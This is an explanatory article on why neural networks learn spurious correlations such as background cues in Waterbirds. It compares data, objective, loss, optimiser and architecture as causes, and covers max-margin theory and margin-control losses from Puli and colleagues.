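# Gradient descent and spurious correlations: what causes learned biases, and which training methods avoid them

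## The question and the terms it needs

A spurious correlation is a pattern in a dataset in which some feature of the input tends to accompany the right answer but does not determine it. Models trained on such data often come to depend on that feature, so they do well on similar data but fail where the pattern no longer holds. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes a model's weights in small steps to lower its error, so gradient descent is an obvious possible cause. The data, the quantity that training minimises and the design of the network are also possible causes, and much of the difficulty is in separating their effects.

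Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) show this failure in a bird classifier in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Species such as gulls, pelicans and mallards are labelled waterbirds, and all others are labelled landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or a lake behind them, and 95% of the landbirds have a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet50, a standard image network, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 97.3% on new ones. But its accuracy was 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing would give 50%.

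A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on both unusual combinations. So the trained network was using the bird as well as the background.

### Shortcuts, environments and groups

The background here is a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the label in training but whose relation to the label changes elsewhere. The bird's body is a *stable feature*, one whose relation to the label stays the same in every setting of interest. A trained model's reliance on a shortcut is a *learned bias*. Other papers define "shortcut" differently. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a decision rule that passes the standard tests and fails harder ones. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses it for a model's use of a spurious correlation. Using the word only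 for the feature lets one ask separately whether the data contain a shortcut and whether a particular model relies on it.

The survey also separates two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when every waterbird photograph carries the same photographer's signature. More careful sampling can remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water, which is one reason a larger dataset doesn't solve the problem by itself.

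An *environment* is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, and the strength of the shortcut varies between environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries, with 80% taken on green pasture in the first country and 90% in the second. The difference between these percentages is evidence that pasture is not part of being a cow, and shuffling the two sets together discards that evidence.

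A *group* is one combination of label and shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest. Two other datasets recur in this literature alongside Waterbirds:

- **CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is gender. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. The ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on it scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.
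- **CivilComments** holds about 450,000 online comments, each marked as toxic or not and for its mentions of eight demographic identities. The version in use comes from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts between training and test data. The shortcut is the mention of an identity, and eight identities times two labels make 16 groups. In the comparison of methods in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ordinary training had the highest average accuracy on this dataset and the lowest worst-group accuracy.

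High worst-group accuracy is good evidence that a model does not rely on the shortcut, but low worst-group accuracy is weaker evidence that it does, because the group may also be small or harder to predict correctly. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat field photographs, where densely packed ears are harder to detect whatever a model has learned. Differences in difficulty are less of a concern in Waterbirds, because the backgrounds are pasted on and the test set splits each kind of bird equally between land and water. However, its shift is artificial, and Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to artificial shifts may not carry over to real ones.

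### How a network learns from examples

In supervised training, someone supplies inputs $x_i$ (here, images) and their labels $y_i$. A model $f_\theta$ maps inputs to outputs using adjustable numbers $\theta$, called its weights. Labels are $+1$ for waterbird and $-1$ for landbird, so a positive output means "waterbird", and a larger one means more confidence.

A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad one output is. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for two classes takes the form

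$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f_\theta(x)}\right).$$

The product $y f_\theta(x)$ in the exponent is the *margin*, which is large and positive when the model is confidently correct. An output of 2 gives a loss of about 0.13 for a waterbird and about 2.13 for a landbird. The loss never reaches zero, so a more confident correct answer always has a slightly lower loss.

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing the weights with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data:

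$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta), \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

This formula describes a target and gives no way of reaching it. Gradient descent is one way. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of slopes of the average loss with respect to each weight, and a single step moves every weight a little downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

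where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step is slow, so in practice people estimate it from a small random sample, a minibatch. This is minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Sagawa and colleagues used minibatches of 128 images, which makes about 38 steps per pass through Waterbirds. On average such a minibatch contains one or two waterbirds on land.

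In a simplified version of the bird task, the model sees just two numbers, shape and background, each $+1$ or $-1$. Shape always agrees with the label, and background agrees 95% of the time. The output is a weighted sum of the two, and both weights start at zero. The first step of gradient descent raises the weight on shape by $0.5\eta$ and the weight on background by $0.45\eta$, because each weight moves in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. Background, the shortcut, therefore gets nine tenths as much weight as shape, and the update doesn't account for whether either feature will still agree with the label elsewhere.

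But the model's reliance on the background after the first step need not last. If training on these two numbers continued indefinitely, the weight on background would level off at about 1.5 while the weight on shape kept growing, so the background would matter less and less. Real networks still end up relying on the background, so something else must contribute to that reliance.

### Five possible sources

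Geirhos and colleagues name four factors that together determine which solutions a network learns easily: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation. Splitting the loss function into the penalty on a single example and the overall quantity built from those penalties gives five possible sources of a learned bias. The split is useful because two training runs can both use cross-entropy and still optimise different overall quantities.

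| Source | What it settles | In ordinary training | An example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which examples the model sees | Most waterbirds on water | Equal numbers on land and water |
| Objective | What training minimises overall | Average loss (ERM) | Loss on the worst group |
| Loss function | The cost of a single output | Cross-entropy | A loss that penalises very large margins |
| Optimiser | How the search for weights proceeds | SGD | Adam, a gradient method that rescales each weight's step |
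| Architecture | Which functions the weights can express, and how readily | A convolutional network such as ResNet50 | A fully connected network |

These terms overlap somewhat. For example, a penalty on large weights is part of the objective when it appears in the quantity to minimise, but some optimisers shrink the weights through their update rule instead.

We can test whether one of the five causes produces a learned bias by changing it, holding the other four fixed, and checking whether the network's reliance on the shortcut changes. Geirhos and colleagues give a small example for architecture. They trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not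 take this shortcut because it applies the same filters at every position, and switching to one requires no change to the data or the optimiser.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the loss function in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They kept Adam as the optimiser and replaced cross-entropy with four losses that discourage very large margins. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. The change of loss may not account for the whole gain, because they also retuned the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) for each method. Retuning is fair to every method, but on CelebA those two settings alone shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) by more than 20 points. Published ERM baselines therefore differ widely. Puli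 and colleagues report 72.8% on CelebA's worst group, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 41.1%.

Sources can also interact, so that changing one has no effect until another changes, and testing it alone can wrongly suggest that it is irrelevant. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the ERM objective with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on the worst group, and kept the learning rate they had tuned for ERM. With the usual mild penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% under both objectives. Both networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, and a model with almost no loss on any group is near the optimum of either objective. With a much stronger penalty, which prevented a perfect fit, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO.

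In the five-way split, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an objective and gradient descent is an optimiser, so the common framing "gradient descent versus IRM" compares two different kinds of thing. IRM means training for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. An optimiser still has to search for weights that meet this objective, and Arjovsky and colleagues give a formula for estimating their penalty from minibatches so that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can be used. Their experiments use ERM as the baseline, which is the right comparison because ERM is also an objective. If IRM removes a learned bias that ERM leaves in place, and the same optimiser trained both, the result is evidence against the ERM objective, not against gradient descent. Rebalancing the data is not an alternative to gradient descent either, because a network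 trained on rebalanced data normally learns by gradient descent too. The alternatives to SGD are other optimisers, such as Adam, which still uses gradients, or drawing random weights until a draw fits the training data, which uses none.

### Two cases

To tell whether the optimiser could be responsible for a learned bias, we first need to know whether the shortcut in the data adds any information about the label beyond what the stable feature provides. The standard for comparison is the *Bayes-optimal predictor*, the best possible predictor for a given data distribution.

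**Case A: the shortcut adds information.** Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three quantities. A cause $X_1$ produces the target $Y$, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ in turn produces an effect $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. The best prediction of $Y$ from both is

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the effect $X_2$ gets a weight of 10/11 and the cause gets only 1/11. Ignoring $X_2$ would raise the mean squared error from about 0.9 to 10. But if someone intervenes and sets $X_2$ to a million, the predictor outputs roughly 909,000, whatever $Y$ is.

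In case A, the learned bias comes from the data and the objective, not from gradient descent. Any procedure that minimised the training error well, with or without gradients, would arrive at the same weights, and a better optimiser would only reach them sooner.

**In Case B, a stable feature already determines the label.** Puli and colleagues place Waterbirds and CelebA here. The bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, and the colour of the hair determines whether it is blond. Once the stable feature is known, the shortcut gives no further information about the label, so the Bayes-optimal predictor ignores it. This predictor is also the best one in every other environment, so a model that learned it would have no bias to correct. Training with ERM is meant to find this predictor, but the resulting networks still rely on the background in Waterbirds.

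The reliance must then have a cause other than the information in the shortcut. A large network can fit a finite training set of 4,795 images perfectly in many ways, some using the bird and others using the background plus memorised exceptions. A training procedure's tendency to pick one of these solutions over the rest is its *implicit bias*, which is distinct from the learned bias that may result. This tendency makes the optimiser a plausible cause. Puli and colleagues attribute the reliance to the combination of cross-entropy and gradient descent, which in simple models leads to max-margin solutions, those that make the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size.

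The distinction between the cases is less clear on real data. Puli and colleagues concede that some CivilComments labels are ambiguous, so there may be no feature that determines them perfectly. They add that case B still allows noisy labels, provided the shortcut doesn't help predict the noise. This is hard to check for online comments, because the mention of an identity may well sway annotators who are unsure. Images raise a similar problem. A bird's species determines its label, but the species may not be clear in an image where the bird is small or half-hidden, and the background then does carry extra information about the label. A dataset that is case B by definition can therefore include some case A examples.

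## When the training data themselves reward the shortcut

In case A, where the shortcut adds information about the label, any optimiser that minimises the training loss well should produce a model that uses the shortcut. Two artificial examples are simple enough to check by hand. In a third, from hospital records, a program that learned without gradients picked up a dangerous shortcut.

### A cause and an effect

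A few lines of algebra give the weights quoted earlier for the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, with its cause $X_1$, target $Y$ and effect $X_2$. Writing $s$ for $\sigma^2$, the three quantities are

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_3,$$

where the $N$s are independent noise terms with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_2$ have variance $s$, and $N_3$ has variance 1. The task is to predict $Y$ as $aX_1 + bX_2$, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to minimise the mean squared error.

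At the minimum, the prediction error is uncorrelated with both inputs, because any leftover correlation would allow a better fit. This gives one equation for each input:

$$s = a s + b s, \qquad 2s = a s + b(2s+1).$$

The left-hand sides are the covariances of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with $Y$, and the right-hand sides are their covariances with the prediction. The first equation simplifies to $a + b = 1$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves $s = b(s+1)$, so

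$$a = \frac{1}{1+s}, \qquad b = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

| | $s = 1$ | $s = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the cause $X_1$ | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Weight on the effect $X_2$ | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared error using both | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared error using $X_1$ alone | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Mean squared error using $X_2$ alone | 0.67 | 0.89 |

We can think of $X_1$ and $X_2$ as two noisy readings of $Y$, with error variances $s$ and 1. The best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance, so the shortcut, $X_2$, gets the larger weight whenever $s$ is above 1. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* includes this among the general reasons why models learn shortcuts, noting that the relevant features can be noisier than the spurious ones.

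Solving the two equations directly gives the weights without any search, and gradient descent reaches the same weights more slowly. With $s = 1$, both weights starting at zero, and a learning rate of 0.1 on half the mean squared error, the first step gives weights of 0.10 on $X_1$ and 0.20 on $X_2$. After ten steps they are 0.36 and 0.55, and after a hundred both are within 0.001 of 0.50. This loss has a single minimum, so Adam, or even a long enough random search, would finish there too. The optimiser does affect the path to that minimum, and stopping after ten steps would leave a model that relies on the effect slightly more than the optimum does. But running the optimiser for longer only brings the weight on $X_2$ down to 0.50, not to zero.

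More data doesn't help either, because the weights above are already the ones an unlimited sample would give. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this more generally for a family of linear and polynomial models in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* In these models, if the shortcut is an effect of the label, or if the two share a hidden cause, the ERM solution stays biased no matter how many training examples there are.

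In this example, mixing data from several environments does not remove the reliance on the shortcut. If half the examples come from an environment with $s = 1$ and half from one with $s = 4$, the covariances in the two equations average out to those for $s = 2.5$, so ERM on the pooled data puts 0.29 on the cause and 0.71 on the effect. Minimising the error in the worse of the two environments increases the reliance on the shortcut. For any choice of weights, the error is at least as high in the noisier environment, so this objective returns the weights for $s = 4$, with 0.80 on the effect. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, worst-environment training amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors, and no such average leads to the stable solution here. The weight on $X_2$ differs between environments, which is the clue that $X_2$ is unstable.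 If we regress on $X_1$ alone, the coefficient is 1 in both.

Whether the weight on $X_2$ does harm depends on how much the new environment differs. If $s$ stays at 4 and the variance of the noise in $X_2$ grows from 1 to $v$, the error of the ERM predictor becomes $0.16 + 0.64v$, while the error of the predictor that uses only the cause stays at 4. ERM therefore has the lower error until $v$ reaches 6. Using the shortcut is a poor choice only if the relation between $Y$ and $X_2$ may change a lot, and the training error contains no information about that.

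### ColoredMNIST

The same thing happens in classification. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a test called ColoredMNIST. They construct each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
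3. Choose a colour code that equals the final label, except that it flips with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Code 1 means red and code 0 means green.

Shape therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Each has 30,000 images, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), so colour agrees 85% of the time on average across the two. In the test environment, it agrees only 10% of the time.

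To see what the best predictor does, it helps to measure each clue in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

$$\text{shape: } \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10, \qquad \text{colour: } \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73.$$

Because the colour depends on the final label and not on the digit itself, the two clues are independent once we know the label. The two labels are also about equally common, so we can add the clues' log-odds. When shape and colour point to the same label, the total is 2.83, or a probability of 94%. When they conflict, colour outweighs shape by 0.64, and the label it points to is right 65% of the time. So the best predictor always chooses the label indicated by colour, and shape only affects its confidence.

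On the training mixture, this predictor is right 85% of the time, with an average cross-entropy of about 0.35. A predictor that uses only shape is right 75% of the time, with a cross-entropy of about 0.56, so an optimiser that returned it would have minimised the loss less well. When colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the predictor that was best in training still follows colour and its accuracy falls to 10%, while the shape-only predictor stays at 75%.

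These figures describe the best rule for new images from the same mixture. A network large enough to memorise all 60,000 training images could lower its training loss further by memorising which labels had been flipped, but this wouldn't push it to stop using colour.

Arjovsky and colleagues chose the numbers so that any method that only minimises training error would tend to use colour. ColoredMNIST is therefore a fair test of whether another objective can do better, and Ahuja and colleagues found that IRM did much better than ERM on it. It can't show whether gradient descent is biased towards shortcuts, because using colour is the correct solution to the ERM problem. ColoredMNIST may also be unlike most image datasets. As Ahuja and colleagues point out, its colour is an effect of the label, like $X_2$ in the linear example, whereas in an ordinary dataset a person labels an existing picture.

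### A rule learner that used no gradient

In the mid-1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The main dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used it to compare eight methods of predicting death from a patient's condition on admission. One was a neural network trained by gradient descent, and another was a pair of programs, RL and OP, that learned if-then rules.

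RL starts from very general rules and makes them more specific by adding conditions. It keeps a rule if the rule predicts the training cases accurately enough, given how common each outcome is, and covers at least one case that earlier rules missed. One such rule predicts survival if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. In Cooper and colleagues' study, RL produced 738 rules. OP then put them in order, giving more weight at each step to the cases that the rules already chosen got wrong, and cut the list where the total penalty for errors on the training data was lowest.

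That last step is close to ERM, but it minimizes a weighted count of errors instead of a smooth loss. The procedure searches over discrete rules, so it has no gradient to follow.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider these patients high-risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

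The rule nevertheless described the records accurately. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in slides for a talk, gives a second reason: people with asthma often seek care sooner. As an invented example, suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, and intensive care cuts this to 7%. If 11% of the other patients die, asthma looks protective in the records. The variables describe patients' condition on admission but not the treatment that followed, so a learner cannot separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the care.

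Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), whom Caruana and colleagues cite for the rule learner, had already described this weakness in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Their data covered only hospital patients, so the model learned to predict the risk of dying in hospital. Using it to choose patients for home treatment assumes that those who rarely die in hospital would do equally well at home. They also tried to make the model cautious by weighting a death among patients predicted to be low-risk up to 80 times as heavily as the opposite error. Such a penalty applies only to deaths in the data, and intensive care had prevented many of the deaths that would have counted against the asthma rule.

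The 1995 paper doesn't print the asthma rule, so this evidence about optimisers depends on a report made twenty years later, although Caruana also co-wrote the 1997 study. Other models provide better support. Caruana and colleagues say that logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, also learned that asthma lowers risk. They found the pattern again when they trained a modern model on the same 14,199 patients. This model adds up a separate curve for each variable and a few interactions between pairs of variables. It also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which they suspect has the same explanation.

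The evidence is weaker for the neural network, the only one of the original eight methods that Cooper and colleagues describe as trained by gradient descent. Caruana and colleagues are confident that it had learned the asthma pattern, but this is an inference from the behaviour of the rule learner. The project decided against using the network on patients partly because nobody could see what it had learned. Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other over the range they examined, but models with similar accuracy can rely on different variables.

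The asthma rule is also right for some purposes. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana calls the pattern "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would benefit from using it. It becomes a shortcut when the model's predictions decide who gets the care. The remedies that Caruana and colleagues discuss all change the data or the finished model, for example by removing the asthma variable, retraining without the asthma patients, or setting the weight on asthma to zero by hand. A different optimization method would still have learned the pattern from the same records.

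### Removing the noise from the stable feature

ColoredMNIST belongs to case A only because of the random flips in its labels. If we cut the flip rate from 25% to 5% and leave the colours as they are, shape contributes 2.94 to the log-odds and colour contributes 1.73, so the best predictor always gives the answer that shape indicates. Colour still affects the predictor's confidence, which is 99% when colour agrees with shape and 77% when it doesn't. With no flips, shape determines the label, so the best predictor ignores colour.

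This is case B, where the relation between the whole image and its label is the same in every environment (covariate shift). Ahuja and colleagues show that ERM and IRM then converge to the same predictor as the amount of data grows. The explanation for the linear example and the asthma rule therefore can't account for the networks' reliance on the background in Waterbirds, so the optimiser remains a possible cause there.

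## How cross-entropy and gradient descent together favour a shortcut

In case B, a model can bring its training loss close to zero without using the shortcut, yet networks trained on Waterbirds use the background. Most of the theory that tries to explain this is about linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the input features. For these models, mathematicians can work out which of the many perfect solutions gradient descent approaches.

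### Where training goes once every example is right

Data are *linearly separable* if some weighted sum of the features gets every training label right. Cross-entropy has no minimum on such data, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing as long as training continues. The predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector $w$, meaning the relative sizes of the weights, so the direction $w$ settles into determines the trained classifier's predictions.

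Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that with a small enough fixed learning rate, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $\|w\|^2$, the squared norm, is the sum of the squared weights, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The vector $\hat w$ is the *max-margin solution*, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The starting point and the learning rate don't affect the limit. The loss has no norm term, so this is an implicit bias.

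Gradient descent on cross-entropy tends toward the max-margin solution because of how the loss weights examples. Once an example has a large margin $m$, its contribution to the gradient is roughly $e^{-m}$, so an example with margin 10 contributes about 150 times as much as one with margin 15. Late in training, the gradient therefore comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margins. The weight vector ends up as a combination of those few examples, which defines the max-margin solution.

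This argument holds only for losses that fall off quickly at large margins. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found the same max-margin limit for a large family of such losses, but not for losses with heavier tails. With squared error, gradient descent that starts from zero instead converges to the smallest weights that reproduce the labels exactly. The max-margin bias therefore comes from the loss and the optimiser together.

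Convergence is also very slow. The loss shrinks like $1/t$, but the error in the direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes late training as increasing the norm while slowly rotating the direction. In the earlier two-number version of the bird task, shape always agrees with the label and background agrees 95% of the time, so the max-margin solution puts no weight on background. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights on shape and background are about 3.7 and 1.5 after 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps they are about 8.4 and 1.5, so background still has 18% as much weight as shape.

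The theorem covers linear models and a few restricted cases of deeper models, such as training only one layer. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for 4,000 passes through the data. The size of the last layer's weights grew roughly logarithmically, and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% after 400 passes to 8.9% at the end. These results fit the theory, but they don't establish which solution a deep network approaches.

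### Why max-margin solutions can use a shortcut

The max-margin solution ignores the background in the two-number task, so it may seem an unlikely reason for a model to rely on a shortcut. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from this puzzle and considers only tasks that ought to be easy. In these tasks, the stable features determine the label and keep the same distribution everywhere. The shortcut takes only two values, has its own input, and is independent of the stable features given the label.

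One of their tasks separates the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They passed each MNIST image through a layer of random weights, which made the data linearly separable, and added one number for a background colour. Then they fitted a max-margin classifier and tested it with the colour reversed. Its accuracy fell as the agreement between colour and label in training rose from 50% to 100%.

They attribute such failures to two kinds of imbalance in the data. The *geometric skew* arises because real digits vary, and separating more of them takes larger weights. A classifier that relies on colour for most examples needs the digit features mainly for the few examples where the colour is wrong. Fitting those few takes smaller weights than fitting every example by its shape, so the max-margin solution includes some colour. The *statistical skew* affects training that stops after a finite time.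 Because the shortcut works in most examples, training leaves weight on it even where the max-margin solution has none. The weight of 1.5 that remains on background in the bird task is an example.

A model can put some weight on a shortcut without making any errors. In the bird task, the background never outweighs the shape, so every prediction is correct. Puli and colleagues raise this objection to Nagarajan's analysis and give an example of a linear model that used the shortcut but still scored 100% when the shortcut was reversed. An explanation of worse-than-chance accuracy has to show that the shortcut can outweigh the stable feature.

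### A shortcut that outweighs a perfect feature

Puli and colleagues built a small artificial task to show this. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shortcut $z$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. The model receives

$$x = [\,Bz,\ y,\ \delta\,],$$

where $\delta$ consists of $d-2$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The second input is the label itself, so a model could be perfect by using that and nothing else. The factor $B$ makes the shortcut a larger number than the stable feature, and hence quicker to learn.

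They trained a linear model with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples, with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, and tested it with $\rho = 0.1$. It reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes. The training loss was about $10^{-9}$, so poor optimisation can't explain the gap. On new examples, accuracy was about 90% when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on the exceptions. The model had fitted the exceptions in its training data by memorising their noise, which doesn't help with new ones. A two-layer network trained on 3,000 examples of a similar task also stayed below 50% test accuracy.

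The norm explains how such a solution could win. A weight of 1 on the stable feature gives every example a margin of 1, at a squared norm of 1. The alternative begins with a weight of $1/B$ on the shortcut, which gives a margin of $+1$ where the shortcut is right and $-1$ on the $k$ exceptions. The exceptions then each need another 2 from the noise. To supply it, we can multiply each exception's noise vector by its label, add these vectors up, and use $2/d$ times the sum as the weights on the noise. An exception's noise vector has a squared length of about $d$, so it gains about 2 from its own term. Noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular when $d$ is large, so the other margins hardly change. The total squared norm is roughly

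$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

With $B = 10$, 10 exceptions and 10,000 inputs, the total is 0.014, far below the value of 1 for the stable feature. Increasing $B$ lets the model use the shortcut with smaller weights, and increasing $d$ does the same for memorising the exceptions. The max-margin solution can also mix the two strategies, and in this approximation the shortcut has more influence than the stable feature whenever the total is below 1.

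Puli and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They take $k$ to be less than a tenth of the $n$ training examples and require

$$d \ge C_1 k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $n$ is large enough. Then with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the max-margin solution has $B w_z > w_y$, where $w_z$ and $w_y$ are the weights on the shortcut and the stable feature. On a new exception the two features together push towards the wrong label, and the memorised noise is as likely to hurt as to help. Accuracy on the exceptions is therefore no better than chance.

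The theorem doesn't cover the paper's experiment. The constants in the proof make $C_1$ about 5.6 million, so 1,000 examples with 99 exceptions would need more than four billion inputs. The approximate formula above is less strict, but with 100 exceptions and 300 inputs it gives 1.34, which favours the stable feature. Convergence is also slow, so the trained model may not have been close to the max-margin solution. The experiment shows that ordinary training can pass over a perfectly predictive feature, and the theorem shows that a max-margin solution can too, but neither result establishes the mechanism behind the other.

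Earlier work often blamed *overparameterisation*, having more weights than training examples, which makes memorising easy. As a corollary, Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut can dominate even with fewer weights than examples ($d < n$), provided that exceptions make up a small enough share of the data. With the proof's constants, that share is less than one in a hundred million, though constants in such proofs are often very loose. The experiment, which had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, is better evidence that the problem occurs without overparameterisation at ordinary sizes.

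Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for memorisation, didn't solve the problem. In a version with 800 inputs, a very mild penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, but stronger penalties lowered it below what the model achieved with no penalty. A model with a tight limit on its weights gets a lower loss from the shortcut than from the stable feature because of the factor $B$.

### Losses that favour equal margins

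A model that uses only the stable feature has the same margin on every example in this task. Using the shortcut makes the margins unequal, because it raises the margin on most examples and lowers it on the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that when a linear classifier has fewer weights than training examples ($d < n$), it can have exactly equal positive margins on all of them only by putting all its weight on the stable feature. Equal margins impose $n$ equations on fewer than $n$ weights, and because the noise features are random, a solution that uses any other feature almost surely can't satisfy them all. With more weights than examples, other solutions can have equal margins too.

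In the theorem's task, changing only the loss from cross-entropy to squared error would remove the learned bias if $d$ is less than $n$. Since $y$ is $\pm 1$, the squared error $(f - y)^2$ equals $(yf - 1)^2$, which is zero only when the margin $yf$ is 1. When $d$ is less than $n$, exactly one linear model has zero squared error on all the training data, and it uses only the stable feature. Gradient descent on squared error would converge to that model.

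For practical use, Puli and colleagues propose four *margin-control* losses, which fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise again:

- **σ-damp** shrinks the margin before passing it to cross-entropy, and shrinks large margins more.
- **σ-stitch** follows cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and mirrors it beyond that.
- **marg-log** adds a penalty of $\lambda \log(1 + f^2)$ on the model's output $f$.
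- **Spectral decoupling (SD)**, which they take from earlier work, adds a penalty of $\lambda f^2$.

The main text of the paper contains a slip about σ-damp. For a margin $m$ and a temperature $T$, the loss replaces $m$ in cross-entropy by

$$m\left(1 - \sigma(m/T)\right) = \frac{m}{1 + e^{m/T}}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

Substituting $u = m/T$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $(u - 1)e^u = 1$, so $u \approx 1.278$. The loss is therefore lowest at a margin of about $1.28T$. The paper gives the margin as $0.278T$, but that is the height of the peak, which is the damped value $(u-1)T$ at that margin. The appendix has the correct factor of 1.278, so the error shouldn't affect the experiments.

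All four losses worked on the linear task, with σ-damp nearly perfect and the other three at 100% within 5,000 passes. On real datasets, Puli and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks and compared the losses with Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, two methods that train a second model using the first one's mistakes or predictions. Each cell below gives two worst-group accuracies, in per cent. They chose the settings for the first using group labels in the validation set, and for the second using only class labels.

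| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
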